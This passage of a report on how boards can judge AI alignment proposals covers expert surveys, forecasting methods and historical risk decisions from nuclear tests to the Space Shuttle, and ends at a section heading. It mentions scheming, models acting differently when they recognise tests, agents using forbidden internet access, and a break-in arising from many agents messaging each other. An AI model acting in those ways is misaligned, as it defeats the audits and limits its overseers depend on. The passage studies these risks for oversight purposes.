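Recordings of the discussions show why the researchers disagreed. In 23% of cases they had different expectations about, for example, how well a technique would carry over to new situations or how future AI systems would behave. In 21% they weighed a proposal's importance, novelty and chance of success differently. In 17% one of them had misread the proposal, and in 9% one didn't know about relevant earlier work. A short conversation can clear up a misreading but can't settle how future systems will behave, so a board should ask its advisers why they disagree before it averages their answers.

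### Surveys and past forecasts

Surveys of larger groups show that researchers disagree widely about the overall risk and that their answers depend on how the question is worded. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace et al., 2024) surveyed 2,778 researchers who had published at leading AI venues. Some of them estimated the chance that future AI advances would cause human extinction or a similarly permanent and severe loss of power. Their median answer was 5%, but a minority gave much higher figures, which raised the mean to 16%. Others estimated the chance that human inability to control advanced AI would cause the same outcome, and their median answer was 10%.

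Extinction caused by losing control of AI can't be more likely than extinction caused by AI in any way, because the first is included in the second. The most natural explanation for the survey's higher figure for loss of control is that many respondents had no settled estimate and the wording of the questions influenced their answers. The survey also dates from late 2023, well before current systems, so a board should not treat its figures as what experts think today.

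People can be experts on AI without knowing much about alignment. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (Field, 2025) surveyed 111 AI experts. While 78% agreed that technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks, only 21% had heard of instrumental convergence, the idea that systems with very different goals would seek the same means, such as power. Carlsmith's estimate of a 25% chance of scheming relies heavily on this idea. The least worried experts were also the least familiar with such concepts. Learning the arguments may make people worry, or worried people may be more likely to look for them.

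Another survey addresses the choice between approaches more directly. For *Expert Survey* (2025), O'Brien and colleagues had 53 specialists rate 105 areas of research on making AI reliable and secure. Ratings like these can help funders choose research, but they are much less useful to a board choosing which approach to use, since an area can deserve more money precisely because its methods don't work yet.

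Some experts' forecasts about AI can now be checked. In a tournament that the Forecasting Research Institute ran in 2022, experts gave an average chance of 8.6% that an AI would reach gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025. Superforecasters, people with unusually good forecasting records, gave it 2.3%. An AI reached that standard in July 2025. The institute reviewed the tournament that year and found that participants had generally underestimated AI progress. It found no clear relationship between participants' accuracy on resolved questions and how high they put the long-term risk.

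Experts' underestimates of how fast capabilities would grow are a reason to distrust any proposal that depends on such forecasts. They don't show whether experts are too optimistic or too pessimistic about alignment, for which there is no comparable track record.

### The Delphi method

The Delphi method is one way to combine the judgements of experts who disagree. The experts first answer separately and anonymously. An organiser then shows them a summary of the group's answers and reasons, and they revise their own answers, often over several rounds. Because the answers are anonymous, a senior or forceful person has less influence on the others.

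In an early trial at the RAND Corporation, an American research institute, Norman Dalkey and Olaf Helmer asked seven experts to estimate how many atomic bombs it would take to cut American arms production by a given amount. The first answers differed by a factor of about 100 and the final ones by a factor of about two, but nobody could check whether the final answers were closer to the truth. Experts might also converge because they are tired of disagreeing, or because the summary makes an unusual answer look foolish.

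A board using Delphi should keep each expert's first answers and their reasons for any changes. A move from 40% to 10% is much more informative if the expert made it after learning of an experiment than if they made it only because everyone else had said 10%.

Adding more experts helps less when they think alike. If every pair of experts' errors has a correlation of r, the average of n experts is about as reliable as the average of

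n / (1 + (n − 1)r)

independent ones. With ten experts and a correlation of 0.5, this comes to 1.8. Alignment is a small field in which many people have read the same arguments and worked in the same places. All ten of the researchers in *TASTE*, for example, came from two organisations. A board would probably learn more from a few people with different backgrounds than from twenty who trained together.

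### Cooke's method

The mathematician Roger Cooke developed a method that gives more weight to experts who have been accurate before. It starts with seed questions, to which the organiser knows the answers but the experts don't. For each question, an expert gives a low, a middle and a high value. The expert should think there is a 5% chance that the truth is below the low value, a 50% chance that it is below the middle value, and a 5% chance that it is above the high value.

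Over 20 seed questions, the truth should therefore fall below the low value about once, between the low and middle values nine times, between the middle and high values nine times, and above the high value once. The calibration score is the probability that a perfectly calibrated expert would stray at least as far from this pattern by luck. For example:

| Below low | Low to middle | Middle to high | Above high | Calibration score |
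|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 8 | 1 | 0.97 |
| 2 | 8 | 7 | 3 | 0.27 |
| 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 | 0.0001 |

An expert could get a good calibration score by giving very wide ranges, so Cooke also scores how informative the ranges are, with narrower ranges scoring higher. The expert's weight is proportional to

calibration score × information score

and the organiser can give a weight of zero to anyone whose calibration is too poor. Suppose Ana has a calibration score of 0.97 and an information score of 0.8, while Ben has 0.27 and 1.5. Their products are 0.78 and 0.41, so Ana gets about 66% of the weight and Ben 34%. If Ana puts the risk of some failure at 5% and Ben puts it at 20%, the weighted average is about 10%, compared with 12.5% if they counted equally.

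The method works well only if skill on the seed questions carries over to the question the board cares about. Nobody knows the answer to any question about whether an approach kept a system safe once it could take over, so the organiser would have to use easier seed questions. Before the ten-fault study, for example, an organiser could have asked experts to predict how much of each safety gap the AI agents would close. Comparing their predictions with the results would show which experts understand how fine-tuning affects small models.

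But someone who accepts the before-and-after argument and someone who trusts the stepwise reply might make identical predictions about those models, because they disagree about much more capable ones. Cooke's method would then weight them equally and would not help the board decide between them. The 2022 tournament suggests that this problem is real, since short-run accuracy did not separate people who were worried about the long run from people who weren't.

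Seed questions could still help with parts of the decision. A board might use them to weight experts' forecasts of whether a method will keep working on a model ten times larger, and then check those forecasts within months. But it would have no good basis for weighting experts unequally on what happens once a system has real power. The board should also look at the individual estimates as well as the average. If five experts put the risk at 1% and five put it at 60%, the average is about 30%, which none of them believes.

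### Can officials tell which plan is sound?

Even if some experts can recognise a good plan, the person who has to approve it may not know which experts to believe. Nate Soares (2023), in *AI as a science, and three obstacles to alignment strategies*, argues that without a mature science of AI, officials could not reliably distinguish real solutions from fake ones. He imagines several teams, each with something encouraging to report. One team's AI rarely uses bad language, another's tests suggest that its AI can't deceive people yet, and a third team's AI acts submissively. Others plan to have many AIs solve alignment, or to give AIs incentives to report one another's betrayals. Soares expects that the officials deciding which teams may go ahead, and how far, "basically just can't" tell which solutions are real.

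Part of the problem is that each team chooses which results to present. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a team with an unsound approach has ten measures to choose from, and each has an independent 20% chance of looking good. The chance that at least one looks good is 1 − 0.8¹⁰, or about 89%. If a team with a sound approach could nearly always find an encouraging result, such a result would be only about 1.1 times as likely to come from a sound approach as from an unsound one. Officials who heard encouraging news from five teams would learn almost nothing about which approach to prefer.

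A partial remedy is for the officials to choose the measure before they see any results. If a sound approach would do well on it 80% of the time and an unsound one 20% of the time, a good result is four times as likely from a sound approach as from an unsound one. The officials would need technical help to choose the measure, but they could get it from people who didn't yet know which team would benefit. Choosing early doesn't help if all the available measures miss the same flaw, and Soares's argument remains strong in that case.

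Some critics reject Soares's premise that AI is no longer a science. One commenter on *AI as a science, and three obstacles to alignment strategies* objects that a definition of science broad enough to include chemistry would also include AI. A defender of Soares replies that machine learning is closer to ancient cooking and medicine than to modern chemistry, because people still can't predict or explain how particular systems do what they do. Another critic thinks officials may not need a complete explanation, because understanding a network well enough to predict whether it will behave safely in new situations might be much easier than understanding it well enough to rewrite it.

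This last reply seems the most promising because it would require a smaller scientific advance. It is still a hope, though, and the experiments on evaluation awareness show that a model's behaviour is hard to predict even in situations researchers can stage.

Carlsmith's *Can we safely automate alignment research* offers a different reason for optimism. Much alignment research looks like normal science, which people already know how to evaluate. Companies also have commercial reasons to get better at judging work that is hard to check, since the difficulty of judging it limits many other uses of AI. But Carlsmith notes that mistakes may matter less in those other uses, and that the improvements could arrive too late if AI research speeds up first. Some kinds of alignment research may also be harder to evaluate than any of that other work.

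Officials faced a similar problem in 1941, when Vannevar Bush, who directed American wartime research, had to decide how seriously to take physicists who said that an atomic bomb was possible. He added engineers to a review committee to get practical estimates, but they refused to give any, saying that there weren't enough data. The physicist Arthur Compton finally offered a rough guess of three to five years and hundreds of millions of dollars, and nobody on the committee objected. The first bomb exploded less than four years later, within Compton's range, but the total cost was around two billion dollars, several times his estimate.

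Bush could also wait for fairly cheap experiments on whether a chain reaction would work at all. An official judging alignment plans can wait for similar experiments on many of the claims behind them, such as whether a method's effects survive further training. But the comparison fails at the most important point. Physicists could show without building a bomb that a controlled chain reaction worked, whereas nobody knows how to test what an AI system would do with real power without giving it some.

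Even if Soares is right, officials who can't tell which plan is sound can still refuse them all without ranking them. Whether they should depends on what would happen if they refused and how much better their information would be later.

### Experts with something to gain

The physicists advising Bush wanted him to fund their projects. Boards have a similar problem with AI experts, because the people who know most about a training proposal usually work for the company that wants to carry it out. They may own shares in it, and their colleagues may have spent years on the method. These ties can influence even an honest expert, who may, for example, check an unwelcome result more carefully than a welcome one.

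A board can allow for this without ignoring such experts. Suppose an employee would endorse the company's proposal 95% of the time if it were sound and 80% of the time if it were not. An endorsement has a likelihood ratio of 0.95/0.80, or about 1.2, so it should hardly change the board's view. An objection has a ratio of 0.05/0.20 = 0.25, which would lower a 50% probability that the proposal is sound to 20%. The board therefore learns more from an objection than from an endorsement, and should make sure that employees can object to it directly, without going through the managers who wrote the proposal.

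The same reasoning applies to critics of the companies. Someone who has spent years arguing that every current approach will fail has a reputation to protect, so another objection from that person is weak evidence. Their endorsement of a proposal would be more informative.

Outside experts may depend on evidence that only the developer has checked. In a small pilot for *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research*, Navaie (2026) examined ten alignment papers. None cited an independent replication, an outside audit or an external attempt to break its central claim, though nine discussed their limitations substantively. Navaie classified the papers alone, and with a sample of ten, the true share with independent checks could be as high as 28%. The result still suggests that a board could consult ten experts with no ties to a company and be relying on an experiment that one team ran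 and nobody repeated.

A board could pay a separate group to repeat the most important experiment, with a fee that doesn't depend on the result. Evaluators working inside companies could examine evidence that outsiders can't see. The board could also have experts judge the technical case before they learn which company wrote it, although the field has so few developers that the experts might guess.

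## What other hard-to-test technologies show

Governments, laboratories and companies have often had to judge whether a technology was safe before they could try it. In some cases they wrote down their reasons, and later events gave some idea of how well they had judged. Five cases are especially relevant to AI: the first nuclear weapons, two particle colliders, nuclear reactors, the Space Shuttle and genetic engineering. New medicines are a useful contrast because their developers can build a track record in small, survivable steps.

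### Igniting the atmosphere

In the summer of 1942, Robert Oppenheimer and other American physicists were studying whether a fission explosion could set off a larger fusion explosion. One of them, Edward Teller, noticed that such a bomb would heat the air more than anything on Earth ever had. If nitrogen nuclei in the air began to fuse and released enough energy to make their neighbours fuse too, the reaction from a single test might spread around the world and kill everyone.

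A small trial could not show whether a nuclear bomb would ignite the atmosphere, because a small explosion would be too cool to start the reaction, so physicists had to calculate the answer. In a 1946 report, written a year after the first bomb test and since released by Los Alamos National Laboratory, Teller and two colleagues compared how fast fusing nuclei add energy to hot air with how fast the air loses energy as radiation. Fast electrons produce this radiation, which escapes because air is transparent to it. If the losses exceed the gains at every temperature, the reaction dies out.

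Where they were unsure, the three physicists deliberately exaggerated the danger. For example, they assumed that nitrogen nuclei fused every time they collided with enough energy. The 2026 forum post *Nuclear physics of Alex Zhao's comment*, which explains the report, puts the smallest safety margin at 1.6, so the losses were always at least 1.6 times the gains. The margin was that small only at temperatures of billions of degrees. To keep a reaction going, a bomb would also have had to heat a ball of air 57 metres in radius to such a temperature, and the first bomb fell short of that by a factor of about 100 million.

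The early calculations had convinced even Teller that the bomb wouldn't ignite the atmosphere, and the post corrects the popular story that the scientists tested it thinking it might. But Ord (2022), in *Lessons from the Development of the Atomic Bomb*, criticises the way they reached this conclusion. Wartime secrecy ruled out external review, and the scientists had a motive to find the bomb safe because their country would benefit from it. Ord suggests that the project could have set up one team to make the strongest case against going ahead, and another to analyse the problem independently.

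Nobody seems to have agreed on an acceptable risk either. Arthur Compton, a physicist on the bomb project, reportedly said later that he would have stopped the tests if the chance of catastrophe had been more than three in a million, and that the calculations gave slightly less. Kent (2003), in *A critical look at risk assessments for global catastrophes*, finds nothing in the 1946 report that could produce such a number. Kent asked Hans Bethe, another leading physicist on the project, who replied through an intermediary that Compton had made the number up "off the top of his head" and that it was far too high. If Compton meant it, he was willing to accept an expected loss of about 7,000 lives, based on a world population of roughly 2.3 billion.

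### Castle Bravo

In March 1954, scientists at the same laboratory badly underestimated the power of a hydrogen bomb they had designed for Castle Bravo, a test at Bikini Atoll in the Marshall Islands. Nuclear Weapon Archive gives their forecast as 6 megatons, with a range of 4 to 8. The bomb exploded with a force of 15 megatons.

The fuel in the Castle Bravo bomb contained two kinds of lithium, and the designers assumed that only lithium-6 would contribute to the explosion. But fast neutrons also split the lithium-7, which produced more fuel for the fusion. According to Ord, the lithium-7 contributed more energy than the lithium-6. The designers had left out a reaction, much as Lord Kelvin's estimate of the Earth's age had left out radioactive heating.

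Ord uses Bravo to question the earlier calculation. Before risking everyone's lives, people should want the chance of a major error to be below 1%. Yet the scientists who worked on Bravo made a major error even though they had spent longer on their calculation and knew more about fusion. This is a good reason to distrust the earlier scientists' confidence, but the size of the error also matters. Bravo's yield was 2.5 times the forecast. An error of that size would have wiped out the margin of 1.6 but made little difference to the factor of 100 million. The argument against ignition was therefore stronger than its weakest step. A board could similarly ask how large an error would invalidate a developer's safety argument.

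The planners of Bravo also misjudged the fallout, for a different reason. In 1952 the United States had tested a 10.4-megaton device called Mike. Nobody knew how much fallout to expect, so the task force evacuated the nearest inhabited atoll. The measured fallout was puzzlingly small. *CASTLE BRAVO* (2013), a history published by an American defence agency, describes how the "misleading lessons from MIKE", together with budget cuts, led planners to think they could run the next tests without evacuating the nearby atolls. Bravo overexposed about 665 islanders to radiation.

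Mike was a full-scale trial of a similar bomb at a similar place, but its light fallout didn't predict the fallout from the later test. The planners had treated that one measurement as showing that their earlier caution was unnecessary, without knowing why the fallout had been so light. An AI developer could make the same mistake by dropping a safeguard after a new model behaved better than expected, before finding out why.

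### Two particle colliders

In 1999 Brookhaven National Laboratory was about to start the Relativistic Heavy Ion Collider (RHIC), which would smash gold nuclei together. Some people worried that it would create a black hole. *The Black Hole Case* (2009) describes how the physicist Frank Wilczek, while trying to calm this fear, started another by mentioning strangelets. These are hypothetical lumps of an unusual form of matter that might turn everything they touched into more strangelets. He called such a disaster "not plausible", but the media reported it, and Brookhaven asked four physicists, including Wilczek, to write a report.

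For a strangelet to destroy the Earth, strange matter would have to be stable, strangelets would have to be able to carry a negative charge, and the collider would have to be able to make them. A strangelet would then have to survive its first collisions with ordinary matter and start a runaway reaction. Physicists had strong theoretical reasons to reject the first three conditions. *Review of Speculative "Disaster Scenarios" at RHIC* also cited evidence from the Moon, which has survived 4.5 billion years of being hit by cosmic rays. It concluded that established physics "firmly excluded" the disasters and that there was no reason to delay the collider.

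The Moon argument gave an upper limit on the risk over the collider's planned ten years. In the first version of the report, this limit was as high as 1 in 10,000 under cautious assumptions, and the four described it as leaving "a comfortable margin of error". Strangelets would also destroy stars, so another group used the observed rate of exploding stars and got an upper limit of 2 in 100 million.

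Kent objected that neither limit was reassuring once it was multiplied by the number of people who would die. With a world population of 6 billion,

2 × 10⁻⁸ × 6 × 10⁹ = 120 expected deaths

and the first report's limit of 1 in 10,000 gives 600,000. A revised version cut that limit to 1 in 100,000, which still gives 60,000. Kent guesses that nobody would have authorised the collider if it had been certain to kill 120 people. The leader of a panel at CERN, the European particle physics laboratory, called this multiplication "absurd", but it is standard in risk analysis. If anything it understates the loss, because it leaves out future generations.

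The second group also wrote that running the collider for 500 million years would be safe. That is 50 million ten-year runs, and multiplying their limit for one run by 50 million gives 1. Their evidence was therefore compatible with a high chance that the collider would destroy the Earth at some point during that time.

Kent then compared the limits with an existing policy. British rules for storing nuclear waste required operators to keep reducing any risk above one in a million per year, and the accidents in question would typically kill about five people. Applying the same standard to an accident that would kill everyone gives

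10⁻⁶ × 5 / (6 × 10⁹) ≈ 10⁻¹⁵ per year

or one in a million billion. If future lives count equally, the acceptable risk falls to about 10⁻²².

None of this shows that the collider was dangerous. Kent stresses that an upper limit is not an estimate, and that if current theory is right, the risk was exactly zero. The criticism is that the physicists called their limits safe without first asking how low a limit must be to count as safe. They withdrew the reassuring language after Kent raised the problem. But the government had partly relied on the first version of the report when it authorised the collider, and as far as Kent knew, Brookhaven never asked for a new decision. In April 2003 its website still directed readers to the original report.

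One objection is that Kent counts the collider's risks and ignores its benefits. Kent replies that people would refuse to accept 120 certain deaths even after considering the benefits. Another objection is that such strict limits on acceptable risk would stop a great deal of research. Kent thinks more theoretical work, and perhaps a cautious series of smaller experiments, could have set much tighter upper bounds on the collider's risk before the full experiment began.

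The physicists' arguments were also less independent than they looked. The limits rested on theoretical assumptions about how strangelets behave, so a mistake in the theory could have weakened both arguments. *Problems with empirical bounds for strangelet production at RHIC* notes that the revised report conceded that all the limits based on observation would be invalid if strangelets had certain unfortunate properties. According to *Agencies and Science-Experiment Risk* (2016), later advances in string theory undermined Wilczek's reasons for thinking that colliders of the time couldn't make black holes.

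The reviewers had a stake in the outcome. One of the four, Wit Busza, led an experiment at the collider, and a delay could have helped Brookhaven's rival, CERN. CERN later commissioned its own safety reviews of the Large Hadron Collider (LHC), which started in 2008. *Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research* (2017) notes that physicists published no probability for a black-hole disaster at the LHC, although one mentioned a figure below 10⁻⁴⁰ in a talk. Ord and colleagues showed that when an estimate is that small, the main concern is the chance that the argument behind it is wrong.

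Both colliders have run without disaster. This would have been likely even if the risk had been 1 in 10,000, so it is very weak evidence of whether the reviews were good enough.

### Nuclear reactors

Enough reactor accidents have happened for people to compare a forecast with the record. In 1975 the American nuclear regulator published WASH-1400, a study directed by Norman Rasmussen of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology. Reactors of the kind it examined had never had a meltdown, so the team could not estimate the risk by counting past accidents. Instead it used a method now called probabilistic safety analysis. Analysts list the things that could start an accident, such as a burst pipe, and the safety systems that should respond, then multiply the probabilities along each path to a meltdown. The probabilities for all the paths added up to about one core meltdown per 20,000 years of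 operation of a single reactor.

An independent review in 1978 found that the method was valuable but that the study had greatly understated the uncertainty in its results. In January 1979 the regulator withdrew its endorsement of the study's summary. Two months later, a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania partly melted down.

*Exploring the limits of safety analysis in complex technological systems* (2012) counts three to five core-damage events worldwide in 10,000 to 15,000 reactor-years. That is between one event per 5,000 reactor-years and one per 2,000, or 4 to 10 times the forecast rate. If the forecast had been right for all reactors, the expected number of events would have been less than one, and the chance of at least three would have been about 1% to 4%.

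The comparison isn't entirely fair to WASH-1400, which studied two American plants and not the very different Soviet design used at Chernobyl. The rate also changes over time because the industry upgrades its plants and procedures after accidents, as *Of Disasters and Dragon Kings* (2015) points out. But there is a more general reason to expect such forecasts to be too low. Wortman, Kee and Kannan argue in *Is Core Damage Frequency an Informative Risk Metric?* (2021) that the calculation cannot account for any link between the event that starts an accident and the failure of the systems meant to stop it.

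In the 2011 Fukushima accident, several safeguards failed at once for the same reason, which engineers call a common-cause failure. An earthquake cut off the plant's outside power, and the tsunami it caused flooded most of the backup generators. Three reactors melted down, which is why the worldwide count can be either three accidents or five reactors.

Suppose that a plant loses outside power once in 1,000 years, and that each of its two backup generators fails 1% of the time. If the failures are independent, the plant loses all power with a probability of

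0.001 × 0.01 × 0.01 = 10⁻⁷ per year

or once in ten million years. Now suppose that one power loss in ten comes from a flood that also destroys both generators. The probability rises to about 10⁻⁴, which is a thousand times higher. Audits of an AI model have the same weakness if the model can recognise them all as tests.

The detailed analysis in WASH-1400 held up better than its overall risk estimate. It had identified small leaks and operator mistakes as important sources of risk, and the Three Mile Island accident involved both. This kind of analysis can also help compare designs, because an error in the analysis that affects two designs equally doesn't change which one is rated safer. A board reviewing an AI alignment proposal could learn more from the developer's list of ways it might fail than from the final probability estimate.

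### The Space Shuttle

People within the Space Shuttle project gave very different estimates of its risk before anyone knew the true figure. The physicist Richard Feynman, who helped investigate the loss of the shuttle Challenger in 1986, found that estimates of the chance of losing a shuttle and its crew ranged from about 1 in 100 to 1 in 100,000 per flight. The higher figures came from working engineers and the lowest from management. At 1 in 100,000, NASA could have launched a shuttle every day for more than 270 years and expected to lose only one.

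NASA flew 135 shuttle missions and lost two, Challenger and Columbia, or about 1 in 68. That result is around 260,000 times as probable if the risk per flight was 1 in 100, as engineers estimated, as it is if the risk was 1 in 100,000, as managers estimated. But the first 24 flights, which all returned safely, could hardly distinguish the two estimates. The chance of 24 safe flights in a row was 79% under the engineers' estimate and almost 100% under the managers', a likelihood ratio of only about 1.3 in the managers' favour.

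The shuttle's small failures were much more informative. Hot gas had sometimes leaked past the rubber seals in the booster rockets and damaged the seals. In one case the gas had eaten a third of the way through a seal, and officials described this as a safety factor of three. Feynman objected that the design did not allow for any erosion, so the damage was evidence of a problem that nobody understood. Seventeen years after Challenger, foam from Columbia's fuel tank made a hole in the shuttle's wing during launch, and the damage destroyed the shuttle on its return. Foam had also come loose on many earlier flights, and managers had begun to treat it as a maintenance problem.

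On the night before Challenger's launch, engineers at the booster manufacturer recommended waiting because they feared that cold would stiffen the seals. NASA managers challenged them, and the company's managers overruled them. The engineers' case seemed weak partly because some seals had also been damaged in warm weather. But the discussion had left out the flights with no damage. At 61°F (16°C) or above, 4 of 21 launches had damaged seals, and so did every colder launch. The forecast for the morning was well below any earlier launch temperature.

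Here there was enough evidence to choose correctly, and some of the people closest to the hardware had drawn the right conclusion. But they had no power to stop the launch, and managers who should have been asking whether it was safe made them show that it was unsafe. OpenAI's test of its agents in July 2026 was similar in some ways. Staff had noticed the forbidden internet access weeks earlier, and the test resumed after a partial fix.

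*Big Bang, Low Bar* (2023) compares the Challenger launch decision with AI and considers the objection that the engineers had objective probabilities while people worried about AI do not. It replies that the difference is only one of degree, since the engineers had no large statistical trials either and had to use their judgement. That seems right about the launch decision itself. But the engineers could inspect damaged seals from earlier flights of the same vehicle, while AI developers may have to judge a new system much more powerful than any used before.

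### Genetic engineering

In the early 1970s biologists learned to make recombinant DNA by cutting DNA from one organism and joining it to the DNA of another. Some feared that bacteria with added genes might escape and spread an untreatable infection or cause cancer. In July 1974 Paul Berg and other leading researchers asked scientists everywhere to put off certain experiments until they understood the dangers better. As far as anyone knows, researchers complied.

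About 140 people, most of them biologists, met at Asilomar in California in February 1975. They had few measurements of the risks, so they could not calculate whether a given experiment was safe. They agreed that most of the work could start again, with stronger precautions for experiments that seemed more dangerous, and that a few experiments should still wait. The American government turned these recommendations into guidelines in 1976. The guidelines required special laboratories for the riskier work and, for some experiments, bacteria weakened so that they were unlikely to survive outside the laboratory.

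Small experiments could then test the fears. In one, government researchers took DNA from a virus that easily infects mice, put it into bacteria, and gave the bacteria to mice. The mice almost never became infected. As similar results came in and ordinary work caused no illness, the government began relaxing the guidelines in 1978. By the early 1980s, most experiments needed no special precautions.

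The biologists had overestimated the danger, but their error delayed most experiments by only some months and a few for longer. It was also easier to correct than the opposite error, because a government can relax a rule in a day but nobody could have called back an organism that had spread. By matching the precautions to each experiment, the biologists also avoided having to choose between banning the field and allowing everything.

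Asilomar had weaknesses as a way of making decisions. The scientists who set the terms wanted to do the experiments, and the organisers left biological weapons off the agenda. The decision was also much easier to coordinate than a pause in AI would be, because relatively few laboratories could do the work, most of them depended on public funds, and companies had not yet invested billions in it.

### Drug trials

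Medicine shows how developers can build a track record when failures stay small. After tests in animals, a new drug usually goes to a few dozen volunteers, often at a dose far below what should have any effect. If they stay well, the researchers raise the dose. Next they try the drug on perhaps a few hundred patients, and then on hundreds or thousands, before a regulator decides whether the company can sell it. If none of 3,000 patients has a certain reaction, researchers can estimate by the rule of three that it affects fewer than about 1 in 1,000. Rarer reactions may appear only after approval, when the regulator can still withdraw the drug.

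Testing in steps works only if people can learn from one step before taking the next. In a London trial in 2006, six volunteers received an antibody called TGN1412, at one five-hundredth of a dose that had been safe in monkeys. All six suffered organ failure but survived. The monkey tests had not predicted this because human immune cells reacted differently to the drug. The staff had also given the doses about ten minutes apart, so everyone had received the drug before the first volunteer became ill. Waiting a day between the first volunteer and the second would probably have spared the other five.

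Releasing a finished AI model gradually is similar to testing a drug in progressively larger trials, because the model stays the same throughout. But each new generation of AI is a different system, so safe use of one model is evidence about the next only in the way that a completed trial of one drug is evidence about a related drug.

### How AI training compares

The table sets the cases beside AI training on four points that affect how far people could trust a judgement made in advance.

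| Case | Accepted theory | Informative small trials | Could people recover from the worst failure? | Did the deciders stand to gain? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Atmospheric ignition | Yes | Few | No | Yes |
| Colliders | Mostly | Yes, from cosmic rays | No | Yes |
| Reactors | For the physics, but not for accident rates | For parts, but not for whole accidents | Partly, with lasting local damage | Operators did; regulators less so |
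| Space Shuttle | For the physics, but not for damaged parts | Yes, but managers misread them | The programme could, but the crews could not | Yes |
| Recombinant DNA | Partly | Yes | Perhaps not | Yes |
| New drugs | Rarely complete | Yes | Usually, for society | Companies do; regulators less so |
| AI training | No | Only while systems are too weak to take over | No | Companies do |

In the two cases where a mistake could have killed everyone, the people deciding relied mainly on theory. Physicists had tested the relevant laws in thousands of other experiments and could use them to predict the result of the new one. AI developers have no comparable theory of how training shapes a model's aims, so the success of the calculation about the atmosphere is a poor reason to trust a calculation about AI. AI training has stakes like those of the bomb test, but the evidence is closer to what NASA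 had: a short run of successes, several unexplained faults, and experts whose risk estimates differ by a large factor.

Small trials can make up for a lack of theory, as they did for recombinant DNA. Those trials were informative because bacteria behave the same way whether or not anyone is testing them, and because the organisms in the trials were much like those used later. AI systems may behave differently when they are being tested, and later systems may be unlike the ones tested. This favours proposals that keep each new system close to the last one, and it makes experiments on evaluation awareness especially valuable.

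Decision-makers' interests don't reliably predict whether they will overestimate or underestimate a risk. NASA's managers wanted to fly and greatly underestimated the risk, while the biologists overestimated the risk of experiments they wanted to do. One difference is that many of the biologists who raised the concern could also decide what to do about it, while the booster engineers had to persuade people who had a schedule to keep. An AI company could copy the biologists' arrangement by letting the staff who examine a model's failures stop its training, and by allowing management to overrule them only in writing and after telling the board.

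The forecasts in these cases were off by a factor of 2.5 for Bravo, 4 to 10 for reactors, and about 1,500 for the shuttle managers. A board shouldn't average these errors and apply the result to AI, but it can use them to test a decision. If a developer puts the risk of catastrophe at 0.1% and the board would refuse at 1%, a tenfold underestimate, the top of the range for reactors, would be enough to change the board's decision.

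By Kent's standard, even 0.1% is enormous, because with about 8 billion people alive it amounts to 8 million expected deaths. Critics call this kind of reasoning Pascal's mugging, because if tiny probabilities count whenever the harm is large enough, anyone can block anything by imagining a big enough disaster. *Big Bang, Low Bar* replies that this objection doesn't apply to AI, because the probabilities people claim for an AI disaster are far from tiny. The larger difference between AI and the colliders is that delaying AI may also do great harm if another developer goes ahead, which was hardly a concern with the colliders.

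### Picking a method too early

Most of these cases concern whether to go ahead with a technology. The atomic bomb project also had to choose between methods before it knew which would work, and its record is mixed. The Americans developed a uranium bomb and a plutonium bomb at the same time, although the two needed very different work. Ord reports that they finished the first of each within three days of each other. They also tried several ways of separating the kind of uranium the bomb needed, because they had far more money than time.

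The Americans still gave up on one good method, the centrifuge, when it ran into practical trouble during the war. Small teams later made centrifuges work with fairly minor changes, and the machines proved about 50 times as efficient as the other methods. The wartime engineers had committed to a basic design too early and kept adjusting it when they should have rethought it.

German scientists made a more basic mistake by mismeasuring how well graphite would work in a reactor. They chose heavy water instead, and the Allies repeatedly sabotaged their only supply of it. British scientists made a similar error with graphite, but the Americans told them about it. The German team never learned of its error, and nobody repeated its measurement.

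An AI company could likewise reject debate or some other approach because of one badly run experiment, which is another reason to pay a second team to repeat such experiments. The company could also keep two or three approaches going on small models, but it should be much more careful about copying the Americans at full scale. When one of their methods failed, they lost money. If a company trained three very capable systems by three methods, the worst of them could cause a catastrophe.

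### Disasters that leave no record

History is an unreliable guide to risks that could kill everyone. If the first atomic bomb had ignited the atmosphere, nobody would be alive to record the failure. Anyone looking back will therefore find that humanity survived every such risk, however dangerous those risks were.

If 1,000 planets each ran an experiment with a 20% chance of destroying all life, about 800 would survive, and the inhabitants of each would see a perfect safety record. They would see the same record if the risk were one in a billion. Philosophers disagree about how much people can infer from their own survival, but it is clearly weaker evidence of safety than a record that people would still be alive to see if things had gone badly.

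Some evidence avoids the problem. The argument from exploding stars was useful partly because people on Earth could have seen strangelets destroy a distant star and survived to report it. Disasters that kill only some people also leave witnesses, so Bravo, Fukushima and Challenger are better evidence of how well experts judge risk than the world's survival is.

Those cases have the opposite bias, though. They are famous because something went wrong, while the many weapons tests that came close to their forecasts get less attention, so the errors here probably overstate how badly engineers usually forecast. AI developers could collect a better sample by publishing a forecast and a range before each major test, including tests that nobody expects to be interesting. Bravo's designers gave a range of 4 to 8 megatons, and one result showed that it was too narrow. With fifty such forecasts from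 each company, a board could see how often its developers' ranges had missed, although the record would include only failures that people had survived.

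## Safety cases: combining the evidence into one argument

A board may have theorems, test scores, incident reports and expert opinions that nobody has combined into one argument. In several dangerous industries, the developer must do this by writing a safety case, which is a structured, evidence-backed argument that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use. Britain formally introduced safety cases for its nuclear industry in 1965, and other industries, including car making and healthcare, later adopted them (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, *Clear, Compelling Arguments*, 2026).

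### The parts of a safety case

A safety case starts with a main claim, such as "using this model as a research agent inside the company for the next year has less than a 0.1% chance of causing a catastrophe". The developer divides this into smaller claims that would together make it true, and keeps dividing until evidence such as a test result can support each one. The developer also states any assumptions, for example that nobody will steal the model. Developers often draw the result as a tree, so that readers can see how much of the argument depends on any one part.

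*Safety Cases* (Clymer, Gabrieli and colleagues, 2024) adapted this to AI systems that might cause a catastrophe. The developer describes the system and its setting, lists the outcomes the system must not cause, and justifies its assumptions about the setting. The developer then divides the system into parts, such as one agent and the program that monitors it, and argues first that no part is likely to cause any of the listed outcomes alone, then that the parts are unlikely to cause one together. Without this last step, a safety case would probably have missed the Hugging Face break-in, which grew out of hundreds of agents exchanging messages.

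Dividing a claim into sub-claims makes it easier to check, but the chance that at least one sub-claim is false can be as high as the sum of their individual chances. If ten sub-claims each have a 1% chance of being false, there could be a 10% chance that the argument fails somewhere. The chance of catastrophe may be lower, since the system might be safe even if the argument is wrong, but by Ord and colleagues' formula, a stated risk of 0.1% could still be far too low.

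### Four kinds of argument

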